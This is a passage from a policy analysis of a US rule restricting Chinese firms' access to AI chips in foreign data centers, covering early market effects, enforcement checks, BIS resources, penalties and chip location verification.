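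Some effects have already appeared at smaller developers. Jeong reports, citing Reuters, that Zhipu (Z.ai) ran into difficulty with GLM-5.5, a model it had planned to release in November. The rule alone was probably not responsible, because it was only days old and allowed existing contracts to continue. However, sellers had begun to refuse Chinese tenants, and Nvidia had limited its customers' Chinese business before the rule came out.

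Alibaba said on November 19 that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad, and that it was still assessing the consequences. Its capital spending for July to September was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), 60% more than a year before, according to the Associated Press report *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). In September Alibaba presented the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called China's most powerful AI chip. The quarter was two thirds over when the August draft became public, and a chip takes years to design, so neither the spending nor the chip was a response to the rule, but both show that Alibaba was preparing for a shortage of foreign chips well before November.

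Other developers are turning to Huawei. DeepSeek has adapted recent models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Parekh, relaying the New York Times, describes Huawei as central to China's AI effort. But running a finished model on these chips does not show that they can handle the training Chinese companies have done abroad.

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to reverse their old division of work, according to AIAIAI.FYI, by training models at home and serving users from abroad. This would suit the rule's incentives, since they could train on licensed H200s in China and serve users from small foreign sites below the threshold or through foreign companies running published models. But Nvidia's Blackwells, the best chips for training, would remain outside China.

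The clearest changes so far are among the companies that build for Chinese tenants. Jeong reports that DAMAC, a UAE company that had reportedly supplied Nvidia computing to Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), relaying Bloomberg, describes four loans worth $7.8 billion in total for projects that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The loans face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but as of late November nobody had reported a canceled loan. No large Chinese tenant has announced moving work out of a foreign data center, and no reliable figure exists for new orders of domestic chips since the rule.

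These delays matter because most of the capacity that Chinese companies hoped to rent in 2027 does not exist yet. Adding 1.8 million H100-equivalents would take about 790,000 B200s, which would cost about $55 billion at the price of ByteDance's project in Malaysia, about $70,000 a chip. The four loans equal about a seventh of that sum. A lender that waits until BIS has decided its first applications could delay a project by months, even if BIS approves it.

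## Whether the rule can be enforced

The estimates of how much computing power the rule could remove assume that data centers obey it. BIS cannot watch them all, so it depends on chip sellers to check data centers and on data centers to check their tenants. It must then notice when sellers or data centers fail to do so and find a way to punish companies that may have no office or bank account in the United States.

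### What a chip seller can check

A seller is liable if it knows that its chips will go to a data center above the threshold, or deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published 18 months before the rule, lists 11 warning signs for sellers to check. They include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, one that will not say where its ultimate parent is based, and a data center that cannot show it has enough power and cooling for the servers it ordered. A company that rents out computing power is suspect if it cannot confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. BIS also recommends visiting the data center or sending an independent auditor.

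These checks work best against crude smuggling. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with using a Tampa real estate company to send Nvidia chips to China, according to the Select Committee on the CCP. A supplier that asked why a real estate company needed AI chips might have stopped the sale.

These checks work less well for remote access. Many honest companies that rent out AI chips also started after October 2022, so the first warning sign is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A data center's statement about its users can be true at delivery and false a year later. An auditor can count servers but can't tell from the machines who logs in to them, and even the count can be wrong. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro and two associates used dummy servers and false documents to deceive auditors while diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers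 to China.

BIS advised extra scrutiny of data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of advanced servers. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 10 megawatts would power roughly 7,100 chips, more than nine times the November threshold. A two-megawatt site could therefore exceed the threshold without getting the extra scrutiny.

Some sellers have reportedly refused to supply data centers that have Chinese tenants. This may keep more chips from Chinese companies, but it also gives data centers a reason to hide their Chinese tenants.

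### Tenants that are hard to identify

The largest customers are the easiest to identify. A contract for 36,000 chips involves lenders, lawyers and builders, and journalists had already linked ByteDance to one of that size. Smaller customers have a better chance of hiding. Tan warns that shell companies can conceal a customer's owners and that virtual private networks can disguise where its users are. Only shell companies are a serious problem under the November rule, because it covers customers according to their headquarters and parent company, wherever their users log in.

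The law firm Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) describes a "whack-a-mole" problem in which companies on the Entity List kept creating affiliates and BIS had to add them one by one. BIS extended the restrictions to such affiliates in September 2025, then suspended the change for a year under the truce with China. The November rule covers every company with a Chinese parent, whether or not BIS has listed it, so a new subsidiary can avoid the rule only by concealing its parent.

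Payments can reveal a concealed parent company. In a case against ALX Solutions, a California company, prosecutors alleged that companies in Hong Kong and mainland China had paid for chips that were supposedly for buyers elsewhere. A data center operator can likewise check whether the company that pays the bill is the one that signed the contract.

Some customers may refuse to answer even if they have nothing to hide. Kharon, a compliance data company, quoted one expert who expected Chinese companies to become less cooperative as China's blocking law, which is meant to counter foreign restrictions, became more prominent. Under the 2025 guidance, a refusal is a possible warning sign. A cautious operator could protect itself by counting every customer that refuses as Chinese, but it would lose some lawful business.

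A company can also openly move outside the definition of a covered customer. The AI startup Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A company that makes such a move and has no Chinese parent is no longer covered, even if its founders and most of its engineers are Chinese. If only the address changes and the managers stay in Beijing, the company should still be covered, but an operator may find it hard to tell the difference.

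The rule counts indirect access, including access through resellers. The 2025 guidance recommends that suppliers require customers to pass the EAR's requirements on to their own customers. This extends the legal duty to those customers, but the operator still sees only the reseller's account. The operator therefore needs a contract that requires the reseller to name its customers and allow audits. If the reseller sells to a second reseller, the operator needs the same rights over the second reseller.

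A developer that divides its rentals among unrelated operators may not be evading the rule, since nobody has to add up the chips it rents. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS address this by regulating the customer's access directly, but BIS would still need reports from every operator to calculate the total.

### Counting the chips

An operator that knows which customers are Chinese can fairly easily count the chips they use, because its software assigns chips to accounts and records their use for billing. The operator can multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's TPP, add the results, and program the system to refuse any request that would take the Chinese total above 12 million.

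The count is less certain when customers rent by the hour. If Chinese companies use 600 H100s on average but 900 at the busiest time, only the peak exceeds the threshold. Because TPP measures speed, an operator would be safer counting the peak.

A building's owner may know less than the company that runs the servers inside, because it may provide only space, power and cooling and never see the customer accounts. The owner can use electricity consumption as a rough check, since 758 H100s need about a megawatt, but ordinary servers use electricity too. Either company could need a license, so they have to agree on who will keep the count.

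The exemption for recommendation systems is harder to check, because the operator must know what the chips are doing. A long training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night and sends heavy traffic between them, whereas demand for video recommendations rises and falls with the time of day. An operator can see these patterns without reading the customer's data. But recommendation systems also need training, so the operator can use the patterns to decide which customers to question, but not to prove what those customers are doing.

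### How BIS would find out

Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". For fiscal year 2026, the enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million of a total BIS budget that Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, put at $235 million. It had 25 officials abroad, up from the 12 that Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported a year earlier. But Malaysia alone has approved 117 data center projects, and these officials also have to monitor many other controlled goods around the world.

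For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The enforcement unit would grow to 669 positions and have 65 officials abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost of new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Even with full funding, BIS would have to recruit and train 370 people for the enforcement unit, and few of them could be ready by the February deadline for existing data centers. BIS sought only 38 more engineers and technical experts for its licensing unit, although the November rule will add applications from five more countries.

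BIS can learn a good deal without visiting data centers. License applications and reports on exempt shipments will show who is importing chips into the five countries. Investigators can ask Nvidia for sales records, as they did in the Megaspeed case. Competitors and former employees may report violations, and public accounts can show that an operator depends on one customer, as DayOne's did.

These sources make it hard to hide a very large contract for long, but they are much less likely to reveal 1,000 chips that a Chinese company rents through a front company in Singapore. BIS will also know less about countries outside the five. A supplier can send chips to a Japanese data center without a license if it has no reason to expect Chinese tenants above the threshold, so BIS may have no application to examine.

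### The penalty record

According to Kessler, BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Peters (2026), the head of the enforcement unit, testified in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that criminal and administrative penalties totaled $192 million in fiscal year 2025, when the unit's funding was $87 million. The 2025 totals probably differ because they cover different periods and may count different penalties.

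A few large cases account for most of the totals, and none of the civil penalties the two officials highlighted was for AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, Cadence paid BIS $95 million over chip design software, and Bosch settled for $36 million over microelectronics and automotive software. According to Kharon, almost every recent case it examined involved exports to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry.

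To enforce its controls on AI chips, the government has relied mainly on criminal prosecutions, which both officials also cited. In Operation Gatekeeper, a defendant pleaded guilty in connection with a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers relabeled the chips with an invented brand name and declared them as adapters. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over an attempt to order 750 servers worth $170 million through Thai front companies.

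The House committee treats the growing number of cases as evidence that deterrence is failing. The growth could also mean that investigators are getting better at finding smugglers, and the number of charges cannot show which explanation is right. The cases on the committee's list are about moving chips, and BIS has little experience proving how much computing power a foreign data center supplied and to whom. A closer precedent, though a small one, is its $1.5 million fine against Exyte Management for not stopping goods from passing to blacklisted companies within the same country.

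The maximum civil penalty may also be low for rentals. Peters put it at about $374,000 or twice the value of the unlawful transaction, whichever is higher. Applied Materials paid the maximum, which implies a transaction value of about $126 million. It is unclear whether a rental's value would be the rent or the price of the chips. At $3 an hour each, 1,000 H100s would earn about $2.2 million in a month. The maximum penalty for that month would be about $4.4 million if based on the rent, or $60 million if based on a price of $30,000 per chip. Peters invited Congress to consider higher penalties.

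### Leverage over foreign operators

An operator with no American assets could ignore a fine, but losing access to American chips would be harder to ignore. BIS can put a company on the Entity List or issue a denial order, which bars the company from dealing in goods under the EAR. Applied Materials received a suspended denial order, which BIS can activate if the company doesn't pay. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* describes an active order against such a company as "effectively the death penalty", because the company relies heavily on exports. A data center that rents out AI chips relies just as heavily on imports, since its customers will want newer chips within a few years.

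BIS also has some leverage over chips already installed. The EAR prohibit companies from carrying out certain transactions when they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur. If an operator's use of its servers were unlawful, Nvidia or the server manufacturer could also violate the EAR by repairing those servers. This threat is strongest for new rentals above the threshold, because BIS's authority over rentals that began before the rule is less certain.

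The loss of future chips is a weaker threat to a company with one building, one tenant and no plans to expand. At $3 an hour each, ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would bring in about $950 million a year. An operator earning that much might keep the contract and do without the next generation of chips. Its owners could also set up another company to buy them. BIS can blacklist affiliates, as the government did with Megaspeed's, but only after identifying them.

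Banks may be a stronger restraint, because a large data center usually needs loans before it earns any rent. Lenders have already delayed projects for Chinese tenants, and they have little reason to finance a building that could lose its chip supply. Host governments can also help, as Malaysia did when it ordered operators to stop doing business with the blacklisted Megaspeed companies. BIS's threat to penalize countries that tolerate evasion gives other governments a reason to cooperate.

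### Identity checks and chip location

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models that could aid cyberattacks. The reporting requirement relied partly on a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would create a similar duty by statute.

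Neither the August draft nor the November rule would do much to limit Chinese access to a Malaysian-owned data center, because both are aimed at American cloud companies. The November rule also leaves out data centers in the United States.

Chip location verification addresses smuggling. A server at a known location sends a coded challenge to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. The time the reply takes puts an upper limit on the chip's distance, because no signal can travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in five milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, so faking a nearby location would require extracting the chip's key. But a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy.

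The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House and Senate in 2025, would require safeguards of this kind. The original bill specified location verification, but the House committee's 2026 report describes a version that lets the Secretary of Commerce choose any technical measures that can reliably detect diversion. The committee was still urging Congress to pass the bill at the time. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that estimates a chip's location, which suggests that the basic method is practical.

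The two tools detect different things:

| Event | Identity checks | Location verification |
|---|---|---|
| A server moves from Johor to Shenzhen | Usually miss it | Can detect it |
| A Chinese company rents chips in its own name | Detect it | Cannot detect it |
| A Chinese company rents through a shell company or reseller | Detect it only if the operator traces the real customer | Cannot detect it |
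| A Chinese company splits its rentals among unrelated operators | Show each operator only its own share | Cannot detect it |
| A tenant switches from recommending videos to training a language model | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |

Location verification would do little to enforce § 744.24 directly, because a chip in Johor that a company in Shenzhen rents is where it is supposed to be. But verification would make smuggling harder, and Chinese companies will have more reason to smuggle chips if they can no longer rent them. It could also help BIS check an operator's own count of its chips before relying on it.

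### What to look for by mid-2027

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule does not say how the government will measure success. The known contracts offer the clearest test. ByteDance's and Tencent's are so far above the threshold that the operators will need a license after about February 17, 2027, unless they qualify for the exemption for recommendation systems. If the contracts continue without a license or the exemption and BIS does nothing, other operators will have little reason to take the deadline seriously. A blacklisting or a blocked shipment would show that BIS is willing to act.

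Trade statistics could reveal a shift from renting to smuggling. China already records far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia records sending, and a wider gap in the spring of 2027 would be a sign of such a shift, particularly if the average value per server stayed high. A rise in the black-market price of Blackwell chips in China would be more ambiguous, because it would suggest that Chinese companies were short of computing power but would also make smuggling more profitable.

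Rental contracts may show whether Chinese companies are staying just under the limit. Many new deals for about 750 H100s, or four racks of Blackwells, would suggest they are spreading their work across small sites. A sudden increase in business from new Singaporean resellers would be more worrying, because some of them might be hiding Chinese customers. If Chinese companies moved their contracts to Virginia, the rule would be working as written, though they would have lost little computing power.

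Delays to Chinese models would be weaker evidence, because they could also result from American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from copying their models' abilities. Total fines are no better, since one old case about chipmaking equipment can outweigh every case about AI chips. BIS could provide better evidence by publishing how many applications it has approved and refused under § 744.24, and how much computing power they covered, without naming the applicants.
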